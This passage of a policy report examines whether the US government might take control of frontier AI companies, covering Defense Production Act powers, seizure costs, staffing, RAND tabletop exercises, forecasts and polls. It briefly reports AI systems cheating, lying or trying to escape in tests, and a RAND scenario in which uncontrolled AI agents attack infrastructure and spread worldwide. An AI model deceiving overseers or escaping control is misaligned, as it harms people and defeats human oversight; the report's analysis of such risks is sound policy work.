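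Some governments did buy shares. Germany paid €300 million for about 23 per cent of CureVac, a vaccine developer, and the US Treasury took almost 30 per cent of a trucking company, YRC, in return for a $700 million loan. The German stake is the closer parallel to AI, since officials wanted to prevent a foreign takeover of a strategic company, but it was still a minority holding.

Governments more often took control without taking ownership. In March 2020, Spain put private hospitals at the disposal of its health authorities. Britain suspended its rail franchises that month and took on the train companies' costs and revenues, while the companies ran the trains for a fee. In both cases, as in the American railway takeover of 1917, officials wanted to keep an essential service running. The most forceful measure of the pandemic was to temporarily prohibit ordinary businesses from opening.

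Covid therefore supports part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Governments can go from complacency to enormous spending in a month, but only once hospitals are filling up, and they may spend the money on private companies. If an AI system escaped human control, governments might not have a month to respond.

### Would elites handle AI well?

Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013) whether the world's leading decision-makers would handle the creation of AI well. His reasons for concern included their record on the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and the possibility that AI would arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

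He also set out an "argument for hope", whose structure he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman:

1. If visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will precede it, because progress in most fields of AI is fairly smooth.
3. If elites take safety measures, they will handle AI well.

Muehlhauser doubted each step. He wrote that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, put the chance of no visible signals at more than 10 per cent, and expected any safety measures to be insufficient. The cases above suggest that inaction and insufficient measures are more likely than a lack of visible signals. Officials received clear signals about both climate change and pandemics, but the measures they took fell well short of the danger.

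In a follow-up, *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions* (2013), he answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's views. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, imagined elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late. The economist James Miller expected the American and Chinese militaries to race even if both understood the danger. Of these two predictions, only Miller's involves a state project. The technologist Bill Joy was also pessimistic, but pointed out that the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons, which is a precedent for a state prohibiting its own work on a dangerous technology. In his account, it did so because others could easily copy such weapons once someone had created them.

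Muehlhauser said that the opinions represented no group and were not strong evidence. He called the argument for hope rough and not deductively valid. He asked readers which historical cases resembled AI risk, and listed recombinant DNA, CFCs and asteroids among the candidates. In a later comment he said he was still collecting relevant passages from books but had stopped analysing them. His "probably not" is therefore an informed guess based on unfinished research.

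In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI list AI systems that had cheated, lied or tried to escape in tests, and describe the world's response as a shrug. They think part of the trouble is that danger does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

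They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The writer Gwern, quoted by a reader under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, writes more generally that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug.

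Covid is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. In August 2025 such research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The pandemic treaty that countries adopted that year took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

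*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) describes officials who assume the companies have AI under control and companies that assume regulation will fix any problem. It cites an adviser who said in June 2025 that Congress generally did not seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. If the adviser was right, most legislators had not yet met the first condition of the prediction, so their inaction is weak evidence about the second.

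Optimists reasonably reply that people have strong incentives to prevent catastrophe. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Muehlhauser that countries had used only two nuclear weapons in war despite building many thousands. He added that even people who care nothing for the distant future have a motive to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, noted that nobody profits if AI kills everyone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected society to face a series of control problems, each only slightly harder and more dangerous than the last, and to have strong economic incentives to solve them as they arose.

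Christiano makes the most useful of these arguments because he explains how people would learn. Pandemics are a discouraging test, since SARS and Ebola did not prepare governments well for Covid. The responses to nuclear accidents are more encouraging. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies kept their reactors and created their own inspectorate, which became a model for an international one after Chernobyl. Governments also agreed two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, largely because a trusted international agency was ready to draft them.

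Governments are sometimes right to ignore a warning. Experts warned about New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina and about Japan's nuclear plants before Fukushima, but MIT News points out that many other dire warnings prove unfounded. Officials hear both kinds and don't know which warnings will prove correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a minor AI disaster might provoke a harsh response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to, though that government was largely unrelated to the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that officials who already want to ban superintelligence could use an AI accident in the same way. Officials who want a state project could also use one, much as Burleson used the First World War to win control of the telephones.

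### What made early action easier

Scientific agreement did less to speed up government action than one might expect. The biologists of 1974 didn't know whether their experiments were dangerous, yet they had rules within two years. Climate scientists broadly agreed by the 1990s, and governments still moved slowly. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Muehlhauser wondered whether the study of AI risk had reached the stage of CFC research in 1980 or of climate science in 1975, when a few scientists had an initial case but no consensus. Experts still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, which gives officials an excuse to wait, though they could still act.

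Governments have not always needed to see harm before acting. The United States banned CFC sprays before scientists discovered the ozone hole, and fixed the Y2K bug in its computers before the year 2000. Visible harm did matter when action was expensive, as with Covid and the wider limits on CFCs. AI caused some visible harm in 2026, but nothing like a catastrophe.

Frontier AI has few producers, which would make it easier to regulate, ban or take over than an activity spread across billions of people, such as burning fossil fuels. A few companies made most CFCs, and one agency funded most recombinant DNA research, so governments knew whom to deal with in those cases too.

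How governments responded to early warnings seems to have depended most on what they and the public would have to give up. The early measures on recombinant DNA, CFC sprays and asteroids were all inexpensive, and people could keep most of what they valued. A ban on superintelligence could let customers keep using today's AI models. But investors have put money into developing much more capable systems, and a government that stopped alone might fear falling behind China. A takeover would cost even more than a ban if the state had to compensate the owners, so it is an unlikely first response to an early warning.

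## Whether a government could take over an AI company

A president who wanted control of frontier AI would need legal authority, a great deal of money and people willing to keep the laboratories running. American law already lets him place orders with an AI company almost immediately, but it gives him much less power to take over the company.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defence to subsidise the industries they favour. A president would therefore have little trouble bringing AI under the Act. Joe Biden did so when he used its information-gathering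 powers to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, though the government has since rescinded his order.

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government the power to compel work, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in detail in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The least controversial use of this power is to make a company fill the government's orders before anyone else's. An AI company would have to give officials the same model as other customers, only sooner. Agencies routinely use the power this way when they buy software.

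Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during Covid. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who says they have otherwise barely used it since the 1950s. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on how far it goes.

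Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand something a company doesn't already make. Some federal agencies think it can. Baker argues that Congress ought to have said so clearly if it meant to allow this. The regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Supreme Court has become more sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws, and it struck down the core of Donald Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

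The question became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's wording slightly favours the government if it wants an existing model without the company's contractual limits on use. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The company could also argue that its training choices are constitutionally protected speech, a question no court has settled.

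An order to develop superintelligence under official direction would go even further, since no company sells anything like it. This is the compulsory contract that would count as a takeover, and it relies on the most disputed reading of the Act. But refusing an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which can happen within days. Many companies might give in before an order was issued, since Baker points out that officials can often get what they want just by having a power they might use.

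### Rationing computing power

The allocation power is also the basis for the idea that a government project could crowd out private training runs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* concedes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can control the market in a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced chips might well meet both conditions if a state project needed hundreds of thousands of them.

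Under the Act, a president would have a weaker case for stopping everyone from training a superintelligent model than for racing to build one. To stop training, he would have to argue that the armed forces benefit when chips do other work or stand idle. He could try to make allocations conditional on data centres not carrying out large training runs, while still letting them serve customers. The Act's wording may be broad enough to allow this, but a judge could easily see it as a national AI law that Congress never passed.

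Most of its powers also expire unless Congress renews them, and they were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A law of 2 September amended the Act, according to the Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*. That law was a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December and extends a broad range of programmes, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In April a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act for five years but limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so that limit would hardly restrain a president who believed extinction was near.

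One of the few provisions without an expiry date lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. If the leading laboratories wanted to slow down but were afraid to do so alone, a president might be able to use this provision to help them slow down together.

### Seizing a company, and paying for it

The original Act also let the president requisition property. That power lapsed on 30 June 1953, as Levin (2025) told Congress, although the Act's official title still mentions it.

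A president who wanted to seize an AI company would need authority from Congress or the Constitution. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that Truman had authority from neither when he seized the steel mills. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle him to take private property to keep production going.

Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel seizure case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised his action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when he defied Congress. He put Truman in the last category, because Congress had laid down other ways to deal with strikes and had declined to give presidents a general power of seizure. A president today could argue that Congress has been silent about superintelligence, and that the danger is far greater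 than that of a strike. Opponents would reply that Congress once gave presidents the power to requisition property and chose not to keep it.

The law that governs the military draft still gives the president a narrower power to take possession of a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and it covers goods authorised exclusively for military use, so it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model.

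Congress could authorise a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay just compensation, which courts usually set at market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so copying a model could also require compensation, even if the company kept its buildings. The government would not have to pay in advance, so compensation need not delay a takeover in an emergency.

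Stopping a business usually costs a government much less than taking it over. In 1943 the US government took possession of coal mines because of a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate an owner for some of the losses. The government had also ordered gold mines to close in 1942, to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The owners of those mines got no compensation, because the court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government had not taken the mines, since it had neither occupied nor used them.

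A ban on large training runs would resemble the closure of the gold mines. Companies could still sell their existing models, which would further weaken any claim for compensation. A government that feared superintelligence might therefore be able to stop a laboratory's most dangerous work without paying anything, though it would probably have to pay the full market price to own the laboratory.

### What a purchase would cost

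Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in February 2026, before its share offering. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding for the 2027 financial year, and the Covid package of March 2020 cost about $2.2 trillion.

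| Company and date | Valuation | Multiple of the 2027 request | Share of the Covid package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | 12.5 | 17% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | 28 | 39% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (price sought) | $1.4 trillion | 46 | 64% |

No president could buy OpenAI with existing Defense Production Act funds. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 financial year, and even at the March price OpenAI would cost 65 times as much. But Congress has approved larger sums within weeks when it was frightened enough.

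These valuations are only a rough guide to what a court would award. They reflect what investors paid for a small stake in each company, and buying a whole company usually costs more. News of a takeover might push the price down, although courts try to ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes. Buying one company would also leave its rivals free to carry on.

The government could instead pay for temporary control, as it did with the railways and telephones. If a court decided that OpenAI's owners deserved an annual return of 10 per cent on $852 billion, temporary control would cost about $85 billion a year.

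A government could take over an AI company most cheaply after the company's value had crashed. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. But investors would probably abandon the companies only if they no longer expected AI to become enormously profitable. Officials convinced that superintelligence was close would be more likely to have to buy the companies at record prices.

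### What officials would have to acquire

The easiest thing for a government to take is the model itself, whose weights are a very large file of numbers that officials could copy. But in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial ones within three months. To stay ahead, the government would also need the means to build the next model.

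Chips and data centres are harder to move, but another laboratory can use them. Reassigning an existing data centre might take weeks, according to jhallard, whereas new chip orders take months or years. AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud firms, so a government that seized only the developer might acquire contracts worth billions of dollars rather than machines. It would have to honour those contracts or take over the cloud firms' property too.

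Some of what a laboratory needs is abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London, where its researchers could resign and the British government could object. An American order would bind its parent company but could not requisition a building in London. The chip factories in Taiwan depend on Dutch machines so complicated that the manufacturer keeps a full-time team on site to maintain them.

Know-how is the least tangible part of an AI company. According to jhallard, no laboratory has a reliable method for building a frontier model. Researchers guess at settings, make expensive decisions under time pressure, and sometimes get excellent results that they can't explain. A few specialists can make the difference between a leading laboratory and a mediocre one, and California's ban on non-compete agreements lets them move freely between employers. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind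 for tens of millions of dollars each, but it had not caught up when jhallard wrote in 2026. Money and talented recruits weren't enough for Meta, so they are unlikely to be enough for a government department.

### Would coercion break the laboratory?

Setting the law aside, jhallard assumes that a sufficiently determined government will find a way to compel an AI company, and asks what the government would be left with. In a hypothetical scenario, the Pentagon forces Anthropic to produce a version of its model that no longer refuses certain military tasks. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the work takes twice as long. Three or four important people leave within a month, starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Managers then spend their time reorganising teams.

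Investors notice, and the company struggles to raise the money for its computing contracts. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, which divides staff with security clearances from those without. Customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The mechanisms are believable, but the scenario depends on the government coercing one company while its competitors stay free to hire its staff. If officials took over every American laboratory at once, researchers who wanted to keep working on frontier models would have to go abroad or work for the government.

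jhallard judges the takeover by whether the laboratory keeps its lead. A government that wanted to beat China would consider losing that lead a disaster. Officials who feared losing control of superintelligence might welcome a slowdown, provided that the researchers didn't speed up development somewhere else. These officials should worry more that the alignment researchers leave first in jhallard's scenario, because those are the people the government would most need to keep.

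The government also cannot solve the problem simply by offering more money. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) rejects the idea that hiring and keeping leading experts is "just a matter of cutting a bigger check". According to jhallard, many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the mission and interesting problems than about another million dollars.

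Researchers' convictions could also work in the government's favour. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the firm Gladstone AI suspects that many of the best researchers would put up with a remote, closely watched site because they regard the work as a calling. Whether they stayed would presumably depend on what the government asked them to do. People who would resign rather than help with surveillance might still join a public effort to keep superintelligence under control.

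Officials might also be able to manage without most of a laboratory's staff. Every frontier laboratory is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard accepts that this could undo the whole argument. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can fall apart under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would look much more like a defence contractor, which the government knows how to deal with. The government could get its way by waiting, which jhallard thinks is perhaps the most likely long-run outcome.

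The evidence that AI could replace a laboratory's researchers, and so make a takeover easier, is incomplete. Insiders told Gladstone that AI was writing as much as half of their laboratory's code by February 2025, but that doesn't show it can decide which experiments to run. Waiting is also a poor strategy if it takes superintelligence to replace the researchers, because the danger that justified the takeover might already have arrived by then.

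### Could the state run it securely?

Gladstone's study is the most detailed attempt to find out what a national superintelligence project would need. Over 12 months, Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they visited a working data centre with a team of former special forces and intelligence professionals.

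One of the soldiers described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy an essential part of the site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months, and perhaps a year, leaving a $2 billion facility out of action. The cheapest versions of the attack would be easy to prevent, but other weaknesses would take years to fix, because American data centres rely on Chinese transformers and other parts that a hostile manufacturer could tamper with. A single Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the small controllers that monitor servers, which keep working even when the servers are off.

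Staff are a further security weakness. Researchers told the Harrises that some ideas could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. A senior researcher said that well over half of the research staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. A government that took over a laboratory to stop espionage would have to vet them all, and might lose some of the people who make the laboratory valuable. The study recommends a faster clearance process and a wider scheme for admitting foreign experts.

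The study suggests that the Department of Energy would be the project's most likely owner, but most of the energy, defence and security specialists consulted for it, including some within government, doubted that the government could run the project well day to day. The study therefore proposes a partnership in which companies would do the technical work and officials would supervise, closely monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Several leaders with different responsibilities would have to approve major training runs, and a full-time official would be responsible for the risk of losing control of the AI.

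Investors would keep paying for most of the development and earn a return on any models the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The Harrises chose this arrangement partly because of the cost. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, and thought a national project would need significantly more than that each year. At that rate, the project's running costs would exceed OpenAI's March valuation in less than three years.

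The study is better evidence that weaknesses exist than of how common they are. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, the published version is heavily redacted, and readers can't check how the Harrises chose whom to interview. The Harrises report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China seriously, but people who spent their careers countering China may not be typical. Still, several findings count against the project the study examines. The project's electricity use would make it impossible to hide, and the Harrises think it could succeed only alongside offensive operations against Chinese AI.

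### What could be done quickly

| Form of control | Legal position in late 2026 | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training and tests | Used before under the Defense Production Act | Companies may choose what officials see |
| Priority access to existing models | Well established | Officials don't decide what the company builds next |
| Existing models on the government's terms | Disputed, perhaps slightly in its favour | A judge could suspend the order |
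| Compulsory development of a new model | Doubtful without Congress | Staff may resign or work slowly |
| Computing power reserved for a state project | Arguable, with few precedents | Other countries have chips too |
| A general ban on large training runs | Safest with a new law | Researchers could move abroad |
| Seizure or purchase of a company | Needs Congress, and compensation | The company may lose its staff and its lead |

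If the president and Congress were both convinced of the risk, the need for a new law might not delay a takeover much, since Congress acted quickly over the telephones in 1918 and Covid in 2020. If Congress still had doubts, the president would be in a much weaker position, because he would have to use the Defense Production Act for something its drafters never imagined.

Legislation would not make the researchers stay. A government that wants the laboratory to keep working would probably find it most practical to take control through contracts, as Groves did, and leave the managers and staff in place. A government that only wants to stop the work can do so without the researchers' cooperation, but it needs other countries to refuse to let them start again.

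## What policy exercises, forecasts and opinion polls suggest

Within those legal and practical limits, officials would still have to choose what to do about an AI company. RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs exercises in which officials and analysts practise that choice by managing imaginary AI crises. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so each had about 13 players on average. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", so the results are at best indirect evidence of what a real government would do.

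### Playing the government in an AI crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, each with different people playing the president's most senior national security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. An expert briefed the players, the facilitator led them through possible responses, and they recommended a course of action to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

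By then the players accepted that AI could escape human control. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines, strike back at the agents and work with other countries, including China. Their ideas for striking back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, and many thought this might require partnerships with AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Some players in every run wanted AI research to continue through the crisis, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Smith and colleagues report no proposal to take over a developer.

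The scenario gave the players little reason to propose nationalisation. The agents had already spread around the world, so owning the company that made them would not have brought them back. The players also wanted a way to trace the agents' origin or owner, which suggests they had no obvious company to seize. They might have responded differently if they had learned that an American laboratory was about to lose control of a model still inside its own data centre.

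Only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs had worked in government or still did, and 11 of those were in a single run. Another run had nine junior analysts among its 12 players. No players were required to prepare, and they had two hours to deal with a crisis that a real administration would discuss for days with lawyers, companies and members of Congress.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario about competition with China. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built a system that qualifies as AGI and asks the government for direct support. Players often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for the government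 and AI companies to work together.

Players' views on China depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing, as Katzke and Futerman's argument would suggest. This is the closest any of these exercises comes to testing what people do once they take the danger seriously, and it counts somewhat against the prediction. However, the players who emphasised safety may have favoured such deals before the exercise, and the company in the scenario was asking for help, which made partnership an easy answer.

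RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes the model, so acting against the company meant admitting that it had failed to govern it properly. A competitor then released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had in the exercise's first turn. A government that nationalised a laboratory to make AI safer could face the same embarrassment if it later needed to shut the laboratory down.

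Much of the result of these exercises depends on which crisis the designers choose. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which raises different questions from a race with China. Designers also choose which parties are represented. In the Robot Insurgency runs, everyone represented the government, whereas another tabletop game, Intelligence Rising, simulates both rival states and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Someone playing a company has a reason to resist a takeover or bargain over its terms.

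These accounts also cannot be used to estimate how often a government would nationalise frontier AI. RAND's analysts collect the issues, capabilities and plans that players raise, which helps governments prepare, but they did not count how often players nationalised. Even if they had, the 52 runs used much the same rules, so they would not be 52 independent observations of a government.

### AI 2027

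AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that leads the American field and automates its own research. China falls behind and steals the company's model weights. The US government discovers the theft and becomes more involved with OpenBrain. It also wants more control over the company. Meanwhile, China concentrates millions of chips in a single development zone, which holds 10 per cent of the world's computing power for AI.

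Inference Magazine's review of the *AI 2027* scenario describes each government as nationalising its country's AI efforts, but the scenario's own summary mentions only greater government involvement and a wish for control. Under the definitions used in this report, that involvement would count as soft nationalisation until officials began to direct what OpenBrain built.

In AI 2027, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, Chinese theft draws the government in, so the scenario is mostly about how a state might respond to a rival. A teaching guide, also called *AI 2027*, reports that the scenario drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These may have made it more realistic, but its writers still decided what the government would do. They offer it as a best guess, and it should be treated as an informed opinion.

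### Forecasts

In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy a narrower question. The participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire AIR-10, a defined level of advanced AI, assuming that someone in the United States would be first to develop it by 2035. Before answering, they saw data on whether governments or private projects had developed earlier technologies, including the computer and the atomic bomb.

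Their average answer was 34 per cent. The policy experts put the chance of a government project at 40 per cent, and the forecasters put it at 28. Everyone was very unsure, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61 per cent. They divided the 34 per cent as follows.

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
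| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalised private company | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

Nationalising or compelling a company accounts for only seven of the 34 points. The participants thought a government that wanted to lead would probably do so through a consortium or a contract, which is consistent with how hard it would be to keep a seized laboratory's staff. They gave the military or intelligence agencies a 46 per cent chance of running such a project, and a civilian department 54 per cent.

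Larger groups have answered related questions online. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers control of any American AI company or project before 2029. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* concerns only whether that group will belong to a nationalised organisation. Manifold, where people bet play money, has *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* and several similar questions.

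| Platform | Event | Date of the odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | November 2025 | 20% |
| Metaculus | The developer of the first AGI is part of a nationalised organisation | December 2024 | 12% |
| Manifold | The first nationalisation of a US AI laboratory happens by 2030 | February 2025 | 31% |
| Manifold | A top US AI laboratory is nationalised by 2030 | February 2025 | 42% |
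| Manifold | OpenAI is nationalised, or has the Defense Production Act applied to it, by mid-2030 | January 2025 | 32% |
| Manifold | The US or UK nationalises any frontier AI laboratory by 2035 | January 2025 | 44% |

The two Manifold figures for 2030 can't both be right if "nationalised" means the same thing in each. Nationalising a top laboratory also counts as nationalising a laboratory, so it can't be more likely. Either the bettors were using different definitions or too few of them noticed the mismatch to correct it. Small play-money markets often have both problems.

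The Manifold question about the first nationalisation resolves yes if leading news networks or the government call an event a nationalisation, or if the US government creates a project that becomes the country's leading AI laboratory. It does not count a relationship like the one between the government and military contractors. Aschenbrenner compared the project he forecast to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, so the question could resolve no even if his forecast came true.

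The question about OpenAI, by contrast, might resolve yes on a routine priority order under the Defense Production Act, even though OpenAI would still decide what to build. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates soft from hard nationalisation, and its definition of hard nationalisation begins with majority ownership by the federal government. A test based on ownership would miss a takeover like that of the railways in 1917.

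All of these odds date from before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, so they may understate what forecasters would say now. But even fresh odds would not show how governments respond to existential risk, because people can expect a takeover for other reasons. If B is official belief in the danger and T a takeover, then

P(T) = P(T | B) × P(B) + P(T | not B) × P(not B).

The workshop's 34 per cent, treated as the overall chance of a takeover, does not show how much belief in the risk matters. If officials have an even chance of becoming convinced, and an unconvinced government has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, then a convinced one has a 58 per cent chance, almost six times as high. If the unconvinced government's chance is instead 30 per cent, the convinced one's is 38 per cent, and belief makes little difference. A more useful question would ask forecasters for the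 chance of a takeover within two years of a president publicly calling superintelligence a threat to human survival.

### Public opinion

In a 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*. TechRadar reports that support fell only to 64 per cent when the question linked the idea to Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who proposed it.

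Sanders wants a one-off 50 per cent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares. According to Fortune (2026), the fund holding those shares would give the public voting rights, board representation and, eventually, direct payments. That would go much further than the passive 5 per cent stake OpenAI has reportedly discussed. Gizmodo called it "diet nationalization". Whether it amounted to control would depend on how the fund used its votes.

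The same respondents were even keener on regulation. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* reports that 81 per cent supported giving the government authority to block the release of AI systems it considered too risky, and 89 per cent wanted companies to publish the results of their internal safety tests. A politician guided only by these results would seek the power to block releases before pursuing public ownership.

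Support may also look stronger when people judge a proposal on its own than when they consider alternatives. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 1,000 adults could choose as many as they liked from seven policy ideas. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. Only 8.7 per cent wanted policymakers to do nothing. The two surveys asked about different policies, so the gap between 69 and 40 per cent doesn't show that people changed their minds, but it's a reason not to treat the 69 per cent as a settled demand for public ownership.

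Opponents of the Sanders plan can argue that it violates property rights and would discourage investment. The Next Web adds that economists dispute forecasts of job losses. Support might shrink if companies spent heavily to make those arguments, as the steel companies did against Truman.

The proposal is about sharing wealth, which is the bigger limitation for predicting how governments would respond to an existential risk. Someone who wants half of OpenAI's profits to go to the public may also want OpenAI to grow as fast as possible. The polls still suggest that public hostility would not stop a president who wanted a takeover, at least at first.

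### What company heads expect

In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the heads of several technology companies spoke openly about nationalisation. Futurism quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project. He added that a takeover didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, was blunter. He told a technology summit that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, only a fool would expect to avoid nationalisation. Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media. By June Karp was claiming that people who wanted to nationalise the frontier laboratories had momentum. Fortune (2026) reports that he also complained about companies that lay off workers, credit AI and see their share prices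 rise.

These executives know the industry and talk to officials, so their expectations deserve some weight, but they also have self-interested reasons to voice them. Karp's warning encourages AI companies to cooperate with the Pentagon, which suits Palantir because it sells software to the armed forces. Altman could sound public-spirited by praising a government project and reassure investors by calling it unlikely. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, thought that Altman did not want a takeover, at least for now, and that a deal between OpenAI and the government might relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

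Karp expects nationalisation because voters will be angry about jobs and officials about companies that refuse military work. Neither group would have to believe that AI could kill everyone, so his explanation also differs from the one in the prediction. He seems to have reached this view before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, since he said in June that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

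## What US officials and legislators have said and planned

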